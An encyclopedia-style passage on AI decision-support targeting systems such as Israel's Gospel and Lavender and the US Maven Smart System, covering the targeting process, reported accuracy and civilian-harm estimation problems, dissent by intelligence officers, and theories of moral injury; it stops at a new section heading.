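# Dissent inside militaries over AI-enabled targeting, and moral injury among the people who operate it

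## What do AI targeting systems do, and what are dissent and moral injury?

Several militaries now use artificial intelligence to help them decide whom and what to attack. These AI decision-support systems analyse drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and other intelligence, then recommend actions or identify people and places that might be lawful targets. An officer keeps formal authority to decide whether to strike. Israel was using one of these systems in Gaza by 2021 and has used several there since October 2023. The United States used its own, the Maven Smart System, in the war with Iran in 2026.

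Some soldiers, intelligence officers and analysts who work with these systems have objected to them by arguing with their superiors, sending warnings, talking to journalists or refusing to serve. Moral injury is clinicians' term for the lasting distress that can follow when people do, witness, fail to prevent or are ordered to do something they believe is wrong. The objections mostly concern particular steps in the work that leads to a strike, so this section describes that work first.

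### One target, from data to strike

In a briefing on targeting, Van Hoofstat (2017) shows a sample target card for an enemy headquarters. The card lists a reference number, a weapon (the Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb), a desired effect ("neutralize") and the types of intelligence used (human sources and intercepted signals). The reason given for the attack is that losing the headquarters would make the enemy less able to attack civilians in Tripoli. The card also lists two figures, 250 and 12, which are apparently the expected casualties by day and by night, and an instruction to attack only at night.

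Many people help fill out such a card. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US targeting manual, divides the work into six phases, which can overlap. A commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, planners match weapons to them, the commander approves a list, units carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results.

Militaries collect so much data for targeting that software does a great deal of the processing. Computer-vision models mark vehicles and buildings in video, and language models can summarise reports and intercepted messages. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

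In the next step, nomination, an analyst who thinks the headquarters is worth attacking proposes it as a target and opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. Software can also flag the building as a possible target, and the analyst then has to judge whether the suggestion is good.

Other people then check the proposal. In US practice, this involves two procedures, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the building is what the analyst thinks it is. Vetting is optional, and the agencies' answers do not bind the commander. The manual reserves it for cases with a high risk of error or possible civilian use. In validation, a board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Military lawyers advise on those points. *AI in Military Decision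 Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a survey, notes that software can assist even with legal review.

A validated target goes onto a stored list, called a target bank, and may stay there until someone wants to strike it. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, and are supposed to update it continuously.

Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Computer models of blast and damage have helped with this for years, and newer systems can also suggest the weapon. Commanders consider the estimate, but the manual bars them from authorising a strike by a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone. When the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the secretary of defense or the president decides.

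After the commander approves the headquarters as a target, a unit plans the attack, confirms it has the right building and drops the bomb. Software can rank the available aircraft, transmit the order and display the video. Analysts then judge the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

Those steps apply to targets that staff know about in advance. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff go through a compressed version of the same steps, usually within the current 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence but accept that staff may know less about such a target before they hit it.

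Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), describes a similar chain. According to its account (IDF, 2024), first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, a trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike. The commander's staff must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike separately. An Israeli intelligence official likewise told the Washington Post that an officer has to sign off on the software's recommendations. Several of the objectors say that practice differed from these rules.

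The division of labour affects who objects. Analysts know the evidence best, but the order comes from a commander who mostly sees a summary. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of all targeting work, so it is unsurprising that so much of the testimony comes from those staff.

### Decision support is not an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Alexander 2025, *Conscientious Centaurs*). Such a weapon would find a headquarters and bomb it, whereas a decision-support system would show the headquarters on an analyst's screen. Alexander also explains the usual terms for the operator's role. An operator "in the loop" decides at every stage, one "on the loop" lets the machine work but can step in, and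 one "out of the loop" leaves everything to the machine.

People often group autonomous weapons and decision support together as "military AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, rightly object that a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. A critic of an autonomous weapon can say that no person chose the target. With decision support, a person did choose, so the critic has to show that the person chose badly or barely chose at all. Critics often argue this by pointing to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

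Still, the boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of a decision-support system: taking in data, generating insights from it, letting users build their own displays, sharing information, connecting to other military systems and automating some of the steps that carry out a decision. Only some of these amount to giving advice. Militaries can also pair such software with weapons that have some autonomy. Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support" because a system can weaken its users' judgement as well as help it, and leave them as "rubber stamps".

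Admiral Brad Cooper of the US Navy defended the American approach on X in March 2026. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he wrote, adding that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both claims can be true, and most of the dissent over decision support is about what happens to human decisions when the process moves that fast.

### The Gospel, Lavender and the Maven Smart System

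The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other physical targets, using data from many separate intelligence databases. According to the IDF, it flags particular objects for an analyst to examine more closely because they may be linked to an armed group. The Jerusalem Post, relaying Washington Post reporting, describes a broader umbrella system that also takes in estimates from other algorithms and that analysts can query.

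Lavender searches data and scores each person on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to three people familiar with Israel's systems whose accounts appear in the same newspaper report. A person's score can rise if they are in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently change their address or phone number, or appear in Hamas files. Other reporting says that the scale runs from 1 to 100 and that the developers trained the system on the characteristics of known members. The military disputes this description. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted by Fortune (2024), it said that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools that Israel uses in Gaza, including these two, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

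The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, is the US military's platform for targeting and battlefield data. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite images and radar. The user sees a map and live video with yellow boxes around possible targets. After the user picks one, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could hit it, comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen. Staff can also ask language models questions in plain English and get proposed courses of action.

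In exercises, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the work of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The ratio is rough, because exercises differ from war. CSIS also credits the system with helping the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. A cell of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a mistake or object to one.

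### Four forms of dissent

Internal dissent is objection by serving members, reservists or the military's civilian staff. It can be an argument inside a programme, a warning through official channels, testimony to outsiders or a refusal to serve. These forms have different consequences for the objector and leave different kinds of evidence.

An officer who argues inside a programme tries to fix the system while still working on it, for example by telling colleagues that a model is unreliable or that analysts need more time to check its output. This is the least risky form of dissent, though it can still stall a career. Outsiders tend to learn of such arguments years later, from interviews and books. By then, the people who lost them may have changed their accounts to make themselves look better.

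A warning through official channels leaves a record, such as a memo, a correction to a target file or a complaint to an inspector. The person who sends it usually accepts the system as a whole and wants someone to act on one problem. The warning can fail simply because nobody reads it.

Testimony to outsiders means talking to journalists, legislators or human rights groups. It has produced most of what the public knows about the Gospel and Lavender. The Israeli intelligence officers who described Lavender in April 2024 spoke anonymously, and Fortune noted that it could not verify their accounts. Anonymity protects people who may be breaking secrecy laws, but it also prevents readers from checking who is speaking or what that person could have seen.

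Refusal to serve is usually the form of dissent with the most serious consequences for the person dissenting. A reservist may ignore a call-up, a soldier may disobey an order, or someone may apply for release as a conscientious objector, which in US law requires an objection to all war. Refusal is also the hardest form to interpret, because the person might object to the software, to the number of civilian deaths that commanders accept, or to the war itself. One test is whether the person would still have objected if human analysts had picked the same targets by hand. If so, the objection is not really to AI, even if the person's statement emphasizes it.

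Protests by technology workers differ from dissent inside the military, even when they concern the same system. The best known was at Google, which withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after employees protested. An engineer at a supplier can resign without facing a court-martial, and normally never sees a target folder or the footage of a strike. Such workers can speak with authority about the product and the contract. Members of a targeting cell work under military orders, take part in the killing, and know how people use the software at the end of a long shift.

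### Moral injury

Two accounts of moral injury dominate the literature, and they differ mainly over who did the wrong. The older one comes from Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston for 20 years and drew on their stories and Homer's *Iliad*. In *Moral Injury*, Shay (2014) writes that moral injury requires a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. His model is Achilles, whose commander dishonours him in front of the army.

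In a targeting cell, for example, a commander might promise that a second analyst will check every name the software proposes, then quietly drop the check during a busy week. A junior analyst finds out only after a strike has killed people who were not fighters. The analyst followed every rule but was betrayed by a superior they had good reason to trust.

In *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (2009), the psychologist Brett Litz and six colleagues put more emphasis on the person's own conduct. They start from events in which someone commits, fails to prevent, witnesses or learns about an act that violates deeply held moral beliefs. They call these events *potentially* injurious because the effect depends largely on how the person explains the act afterwards. Someone who attributes it to the pressures of a particular moment in war can often come to terms with it, but someone who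 takes it as proof of a permanent flaw in their own character feels shame and withdraws from other people. That cuts them off from anyone who might have talked them out of the belief, and they grow surer that what they did is unforgivable.

Suppose the commander in the cell had kept the check, so nobody betrayed the analyst. The analyst has a doubt about one building but is tired and approves the strike anyway. The next morning, the footage shows that a family was living there.

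A legal act can also cause moral injury. Shay retells the story of a Marine sniper in Fallujah who had an enemy sniper in his scope and saw a baby strapped to the man's chest. The Marine believed that the rules permitted the shot and that his duty to other Marines required it. He fired, and Shay expects the memory to stay with him for life. A lawyer's approval of a strike may therefore do little to ease the conscience of the person who nominated the target.

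Moral injury is distinct from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), although many people have both. PTSD is a psychiatric diagnosis, and its classic form centres on fear, with the body continuing to react as if the person's life were still in danger. Moral injury centres on guilt, shame and lost trust. The clinical article *Moral Injury and PTSD* notes that it is not a recognised mental disorder, and Litz and colleagues did not ask for it to become one. Many targeting staff work far from any danger, so a theory based on fear is of little use to them.

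The research that Litz and colleagues review gives some support for distinguishing moral injury from PTSD. Veterans who had been exposed to atrocities tended to have intrusive memories and to avoid reminders, but not to have the constant alertness that follows a threat to one's own life. In one study, Vietnam veterans who had killed but seen only light combat had more PTSD symptoms than those who had seen heavy combat but had not killed. This suggests that killing causes harm that danger does not explain. But the study found that harm using a measure of PTSD, which shows how much the two conditions overlap. Schorr and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sources of moral injury among war veterans* that the diagnostic criteria for PTSD now include emotions other than fear, such as shame.

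Shay and Litz also disagree about whether lasting physical arousal is part of moral injury. Shay's patients reacted to betrayal by a leader as if to a physical attack, and the arousal lasted, but Litz and colleagues do not include it in moral injury. Griffin and colleagues (2019) reviewed the field in *Moral Injury* and found no consensus definition. Two surveys of "moral injury" among drone crews or analysts may therefore measure different things.

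## What did Israeli intelligence officers report about the Gospel and Lavender?

Yuval Abraham, a journalist in Jerusalem, gathered the best-known testimony for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on his interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community about the bombing of Gaza and the Gospel's part in it. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on his interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generates targets.

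Larger news organisations then interviewed their own witnesses. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published in the New York Times, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets. In the same week of December 2024, the Washington Post published an investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, based on accounts from more than a dozen people who knew the systems. The Associated Press published *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) in February. The accounts agree on many points but conflict on how much checking people did and who approved the shortcuts.

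### The Gospel and the demand for targets

In the 2021 war, Israel attacked 1,500 targets in 11 days. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, it attacked 15,000, or about 430 a day. Officers who had served in earlier campaigns told +972 Magazine that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had run out of targets of military value. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that this time the military went through much of its target bank within days. It used the Gospel to refill the bank. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, had boasted that the new system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had once produced 50 a year.

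The officers complained mainly about how this pace affected their work. One who served in the army's new targeting division told Abraham that staff followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and believed superiors judged them on how many targets they produced. A former officer said a person still looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Five officers told Kingsley that superiors encouraged many of the staff to propose a certain number of targets each day. Commanders chose to set these quotas, which software made achievable.

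The IDF denied that faster targeting increased harm to civilians. In November 2023 a senior intelligence official credited the Gospel with "minimal damage to non-combatants", and the IDF later told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a "human-led process" more accurate. Even if each recommendation became more accurate, the number of mistaken strikes could still have grown. For example, if the error rate halved while the number of strikes tripled, there would be 50% more mistaken strikes.

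Much of the November 2023 testimony concerns a policy older than the Gospel. Israel bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war, and the IDF classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, banks and government offices. People created this category, which the military had used since at least 2014. Sources who had worked on such strikes in earlier wars said the real aim was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. One described being asked to find high-rises where half a floor could be linked to the group. The IDF said it was attacking Hamas headquarters and other assets inside residential buildings.

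### Lavender and the 37,000 names

Abraham's sources said that before October 2023, the army reserved the term "human target" for senior militants, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to gather evidence of the person's rank, find the house and work out when the person was there. After the Hamas attack, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to Lavender.

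Officers set a threshold on Lavender's scores, and anyone above it became a potential target. Four of the six sources said the system had marked some 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak and that the total depended on where officers set the threshold. They lowered it on days when they were short of targets. At times they also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the system then marked police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on them.

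The IDF rejects this account. In its full statement, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called Lavender a database and said it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. Kingsley's reporting partly supports the IDF, since his sources described Lavender as one of several databases holding suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses.

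But three people told the Post about the scores, and a military officer had publicly described a very similar system. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, said the army used lists of known militants to find people who resembled them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that humans make the final decisions. A database can also store a model's scores, so the two descriptions conflict less than the IDF's wording suggests. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also observes that the IDF, despite its denial, does not appear to dispute that it uses digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

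According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90 percent of them were correct. The army then approved using Lavender's lists without individual checks. A 10 percent error rate across all 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

That figure assumes that the whole list was as accurate as the sample. Even if the sample was random and staff had checked 300 names, for example, the plausible range would run from roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The lower thresholds are a bigger problem. If the scores help identify militants at all, people with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so a list that officers lengthened on a slow day by lowering the threshold would contain a higher share of mistakes than the one they tested.

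The staff who checked the sample were also testing for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He worried that the system would therefore pick out other people who communicated like civil servants. If the staff who checked the sample used a definition as loose as the one behind the training data, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

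The definition does seem to have been loose. Abraham's earlier article gives an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, but if 90 percent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were militants, the list included 33,300 of them. The estimate is rough, and Islamic Jihad members, whom Lavender also covered, could account for some of the difference. Even so, a list that long would mean that the system missed few militants.

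The figure of 3,700 is not an estimate of how many people died by mistake, because the army did not strike everyone on the list, and a strike on a wrongly listed man at home could also kill his family.

### Twenty seconds, three minutes or five hours

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to the target's voice. The army assumed that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant the system had made a mistake. B. felt that he had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping his approval.

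This check could not catch the mistakes the officers described as typical, because the people wrongly flagged were also men. Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives and men who shared a name and nickname with a militant. According to B., the most common error arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

The IDF told Abraham that its rules require an analyst's independent examination in every case. People who spoke to the Post described practices between the two accounts. Two of them said that at the start of the war, the military cut the number of human sources it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. Reviews of the systems' recommendations took from three minutes to five hours. But one soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.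 Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

Kingsley found similar variation. Some officers would confirm that a person was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

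Longer reviews could not have covered the whole list at the pace commanders wanted. One person would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, and 185,000 hours at five hours each. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. Working twelve-hour shifts and doing nothing else, they would have needed about seven weeks to complete the five-hour reviews.

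Practice most likely varied by unit and by week, in which case these accounts of the checks can all be true. They are harder to reconcile on who was responsible. Abraham's sources describe a policy from above, under which officers had to treat Lavender's output more or less as an order. The Post's soldier describes badly trained troops cutting corners, and the IDF says its rules forbid the practice. Abraham's account of the approval relies on interviews rather than a written order, so the evidence that some units skipped the checks is stronger than the evidence that the high command told them to.

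The timing is also unclear, even within Abraham's article. His sources put the approval about two weeks into the war. Another source, E., said that the army bombed junior militants en masse for only the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If both accounts are exactly right, the army hardly used the approval. A third source said that a few weeks into the war, around the time Israeli brigades entered Gaza, the list of people to track and bomb grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. Kingsley's reporting makes E.'s version less likely, because the military was still revising its rules for strikes on low-ranking militants in November and January.

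### How many civilians could officers kill?

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked. On several occasions, the army authorised killing more than 100 civilians to target a battalion or brigade commander. An officer called A., who worked in a target operations room, said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

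The limits on civilian casualties are the best-supported part of the testimony. Kingsley's team reviewed dozens of military records and confirmed the relevant orders with officers who knew them. At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, the high command authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars with Hamas, the limit was often zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. On November 5, the military began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. By late January, officers needed permission for nearly all such strikes. B., however, remembers a limit of 15 that fell to five after a week and then rose again.

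In April 2024 the IDF repeated that it assesses each strike separately and not "categorically". In December it acknowledged to Kingsley that it had changed its rules of engagement after October 7 but said they remained lawful, citing the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. An officer could in principle respect a ceiling of 20 and still judge each case below it. The dispute is over whether officers did so. A. and other sources say they applied the number without assessing each case.

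Israeli commanders set the limit on civilian deaths allowed per strike, and an officer who objected to it would presumably object equally if analysts had compiled the target list by hand. Lavender mattered because it greatly increased the number of targets the limit covered. A limit of 20 puts several hundred civilians at risk when the targets are a few dozen senior militant commanders, but tens of thousands when they are thousands of junior militants. The length of the list also affected how officers thought about each strike. C., another officer, said nobody cared when an attack fell through, because there were "another 36,000 waiting".

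### Tracking people to their homes

The army used several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", to track thousands of people on the list at once and alert a targeting officer when one of them entered his home. A. told +972 Magazine that the army bombed militants in their houses "as a first option" because they were easier to find there than during military activity.

Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One source said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He said this made sense to him then, but in retrospect it seemed "like a serious decision".

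The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It accuses Hamas of placing fighters and weapons in residential buildings. Abraham's sources partly agreed, but said there was no military activity in most of the houses where they struck individual militants. Abraham also cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families. Those figures are consistent with widespread strikes on homes, but they don't distinguish the people Lavender marked from the targets of other strikes.

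Alerts went out of date quickly. A source in the article, which Green Social Thought reposted, describes a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved with his family to another house by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Kingsley reports a similar case from November 2023, in which officers had last checked on a money changer seven hours before the strike. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

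In earlier wars, analysts listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had died. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this step for junior militants to save time, so they often did not know whether they had killed the target. The military therefore lost its main chance to check whether the 90 percent figure was accurate.

### Estimating how many people were inside

To apply a limit on civilian deaths, officers needed to know how many people were in a building. In November 2023 one of Abraham's sources said the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage" each home would involve. In April 2024 another said the model behind those estimates was "not connected to reality". Both can be right about the files, which did contain a number, because the second source was criticizing how that number was produced.

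A soldier told the Post that his unit had orders to use software to estimate civilian casualties for strikes on about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided that by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light for the building, and the case could go to a commander for a decision.

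If a district has 400 registered residents and the tower picks up 80 phones, estimated occupancy is 20 percent and the light is green. But if half the people still there have no working phone, because they are small children or their batteries are flat, the 80 phones represent 160 people. True occupancy is then 40 percent, and the light should not have been green.

People sheltering together cause a larger error. Kingsley describes a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family lived before the war. Israel struck it in November 2023 while attacking what it said was a tunnel. If the model had put the surrounding area at 20 percent occupancy, it would have predicted 3.2 people inside. Correcting for missing phones would have raised that to 6.4. There were 52 people in the house, many of them relatives who had moved in during the war. At least 42 died, by the survivors'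 count.

A percentage also doesn't reflect a building's size. In the same district, a block with 200 registered residents would get a green light with about 40 people inside, twice the maximum officers could normally risk, so the commander would have to check the number of people as well as the colour.

Kingsley's sources describe a slightly different formula. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels. It then assumed that each building's residents had left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector. This version handles children better, since those who had no phone before the war do not distort the comparison. It is still vulnerable to power cuts and network failures, which were frequent in Gaza.

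The best argument for such a method is that officers had little else in the first days of the war, when a rough estimate may have been better than none. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis, cites the Allied statisticians in the Second World War who used serial numbers to estimate German tank production at 246 a month. The true figure was 245, and conventional intelligence had put it at 1,400. But the analysis also notes that Israel had drones over Gaza around the clock and could usually have looked at a building before bombing it.

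The military also did little to test its formula. Eleven officers told Kingsley that it rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed a strike. In November and December 2023, Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. Senior American special operations officers also warned that the estimates were dangerously wrong. According to internal Israeli assessments, the analysts' warnings led to little or no action for at least several weeks. The IDF did not answer Kingsley's questions about the model and said only that its methods were lawful. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha had earlier conceded to the New York Times that the phone-tracking system was not "100 percent perfect" but said it gave officers what they needed to decide.

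### Mistranslated calls and old data

An Israeli intelligence officer described an earlier step, the processing of intercepted calls and messages, to Mednick and colleagues at the Associated Press. The officer said the military used Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to compile, transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance. Analysts could then compare the results with the military's own targeting systems. The officer used Azure to find conversations in long documents and spot people giving each other directions, which could help to locate them. By March 2024, the military was using Microsoft and OpenAI tools nearly 200 times as much as just before the Hamas attack.

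A suspect's profile showed who had called whom and when. An analyst had to take an extra step to hear the original audio or see a translated transcript. One officer said he had seen targeting mistakes caused by incorrect machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The IDF says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations. It also told the Associated Press that its tools produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy".

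Mednick and colleagues note that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription and translation model, sometimes adds violent language that nobody spoke. Such an error would be alarming in a target file, but the company data do not show which OpenAI models the Israeli military used, so there is no evidence that Whisper caused any of these mistakes.

The databases could also be wrong. Six officers told Kingsley that the lists of suspected militants sometimes contained outdated entries, which made it easier to mistake a civilian for a fighter. A source who criticised Lavender told Abraham that Gazans changed phones constantly during the war, so no automatic system could reliably match numbers to people. An analyst could therefore attribute a call to the wrong man, even if the translation was good.

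### How much can anonymous witnesses establish?

Nearly all of these people spoke anonymously. The Post notes that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Even a truthful officer might know one operations room well and wrongly assume that the others worked the same way. The four news organisations may also have interviewed some of the same officers.

The number of witnesses differs a great deal from claim to claim.

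| Claim | Main witnesses | Support from other reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four of +972 Magazine's six officers | The Post and Kingsley describe the system but give no total |
| A check took 20 seconds | One officer, B. | One of the Post's sources also said that staff at times checked only the target's sex |
| A listing in Lavender was enough | Several of +972's officers | Three officers who spoke to Kingsley, and one soldier who spoke to the Post |
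| Officers could risk up to 20 civilians per strike | Two of +972's officers | A military order that officers confirmed to Kingsley |
| Occupancy of 25% or less gave a green light | One soldier, in the Post | +972 and Kingsley describe similar estimates without this threshold |
| Bad translations led to targeting mistakes | One officer, in Mednick and colleagues | None |

The best-known detail, the 20-second check, comes from one man's description of his own work. There is much better evidence for the order on civilian casualties, though it is less well known.

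Other sources have corroborated some of the testimony. Kingsley's sources confirmed in December 2024 that some units treated a Lavender listing as proof, eight months after Abraham first reported it. Sources for the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* confirmed that the army had used Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? widely across Gaza. The overall error rate is much harder to establish. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

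### Witnesses who trusted the machine

Several of the people who exposed these practices thought the software was useful. One of Abraham's sources defended relying on Lavender for junior militants, arguing that an army at war has no time to investigate each of them and has to accept some mistaken attacks. One of the Post's sources thought it was reasonable to cut the checking in half during a war and objected only when soldiers "cut all the work". Another of Abraham's sources was surprised to be bombing houses to kill foot soldiers, whom he called "garbage targets", but he still considered those strikes more ethical than toppling empty high-rises as a deterrent.

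B. said that everyone in the operations room, including him, had lost people on October 7, and that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier."

B. has a point, since a grieving analyst may well mistake ordinary men for militants. But anger could still affect the decisions people made around the system. B. called the early atmosphere "painful and vindictive", and commanders set the thresholds and the limits on civilian deaths in that atmosphere. He recalled a strike on a battalion commander in December 2023 in which the army knew it would kill more than 100 civilians, and said this crossed "some red line". He agreed to be interviewed partly because he thought killing on such a scale would help Hamas recruit and leave Israelis less safe.

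## What have officers disputed inside the programmes themselves?

Most of the Israeli officers who described Lavender and the Gospel had used them in wartime. Senior officers had already been arguing for years about how accurate such software was and how far commanders should trust it, including in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, and in the Pentagon, over Project Maven.

### Sariel and the "human bottleneck"

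Yossi Sariel, an Israeli intelligence officer, wrote *The Human-Machine Team* (2021) during a sabbatical in Washington and published it under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." He took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, and the book contains many of the ideas his critics came to dislike.

Sariel was particularly worried about Hezbollah, which by his count had more than 100,000 rockets, many hidden in Lebanese towns and villages. He imagined Israel having 80,000 targets ready before a war and adding 1,500 a day once it started. Thousands of investigators would need years to compile such a list, and much of it could be out of date within months. He wrote that humans were a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them.

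Sariel's solution was a "targets machine". Engineers would train a model on targets the army already knew about, then use it to look for similar patterns elsewhere. Clues might include being in a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member or getting a new phone every few months, similar to those Lavender uses. Staff would then test the model on data not used in training, and Sariel wrote that "usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough".

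If 80 percent of a list of 80,000 were correct, 16,000 entries would be wrong. Sariel expected investigators to work alongside the machine and called the results "mutual decisions", so he was not proposing to bomb everything on the list. He also wrote that a machine cannot understand context and has no ethics. But people need to check such a model's output carefully, and he had listed human approval among the things slowing the army down. It is hard to see how staff could approve targets that much faster and still catch thousands of mistakes.

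In his book, Sariel predicted that machines could take over more than 80 percent of foreign-language analysts' tasks within five years, but that armies would still need the analysts. He expected their jobs to have almost disappeared by 2040. Some later accounts make his position on staff cuts sound more extreme. The Washington Post, for example, reported that he had concluded technology could replace 80 percent of the analysts themselves within five years.

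### Audits and unlabelled reports

Some officers had evidence that the language software was not ready. Two former senior military leaders told the Washington Post that an internal audit had found that some systems for processing Arabic could not interpret important slang. Two people also described an audit, perhaps the same one, in which a language tool's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's would have been. Neither account gives an error rate, so it is hard to say how bad the software was.

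One person gave the example of *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, which Hamas members often used as code for a bomb. The software could not distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. Flagging every mention would give analysts too many calls about shopping to review, but flagging fewer would risk missing a bomb. An Arabic specialist who knew the speakers might have recognised the code from the rest of the conversation.

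A senior commander who had read the audit and wanted to be more sceptical of machine translations would not have known which findings to doubt. Analysts could click through to the underlying information, but the daily intelligence reports that commanders received did not say whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, adding that even the person preparing the report might not have known the difference.

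This was probably the critics' strongest complaint, because a label on each finding would have cost little and need not have slowed anyone down.

Defenders of the software point out that Unit 8200 was intercepting more than its analysts could handle. A former officer said image recognition cut a week of work to 30 minutes, for example by searching thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom Israeli intelligence briefed on its AI in 2021, argued that finding enemy weapons faster makes wars shorter and less deadly. An audit that compares software with a human officer can be a little unfair to the software, since no officer would have listened to most of the intercepted calls.

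The military has since moved closer to the critics' view on language, though. Ynet's *Man replaced by machine* reports that after the Hamas attack, the unit looked for more Arabic speakers, including some to evaluate its AI systems. Ynet's *Machines can't replace people* quotes the officer who heads the Intelligence Corps' language school as saying the war had shown "how wrong it was" to think technology could replace people in language work.

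### The people who lost influence

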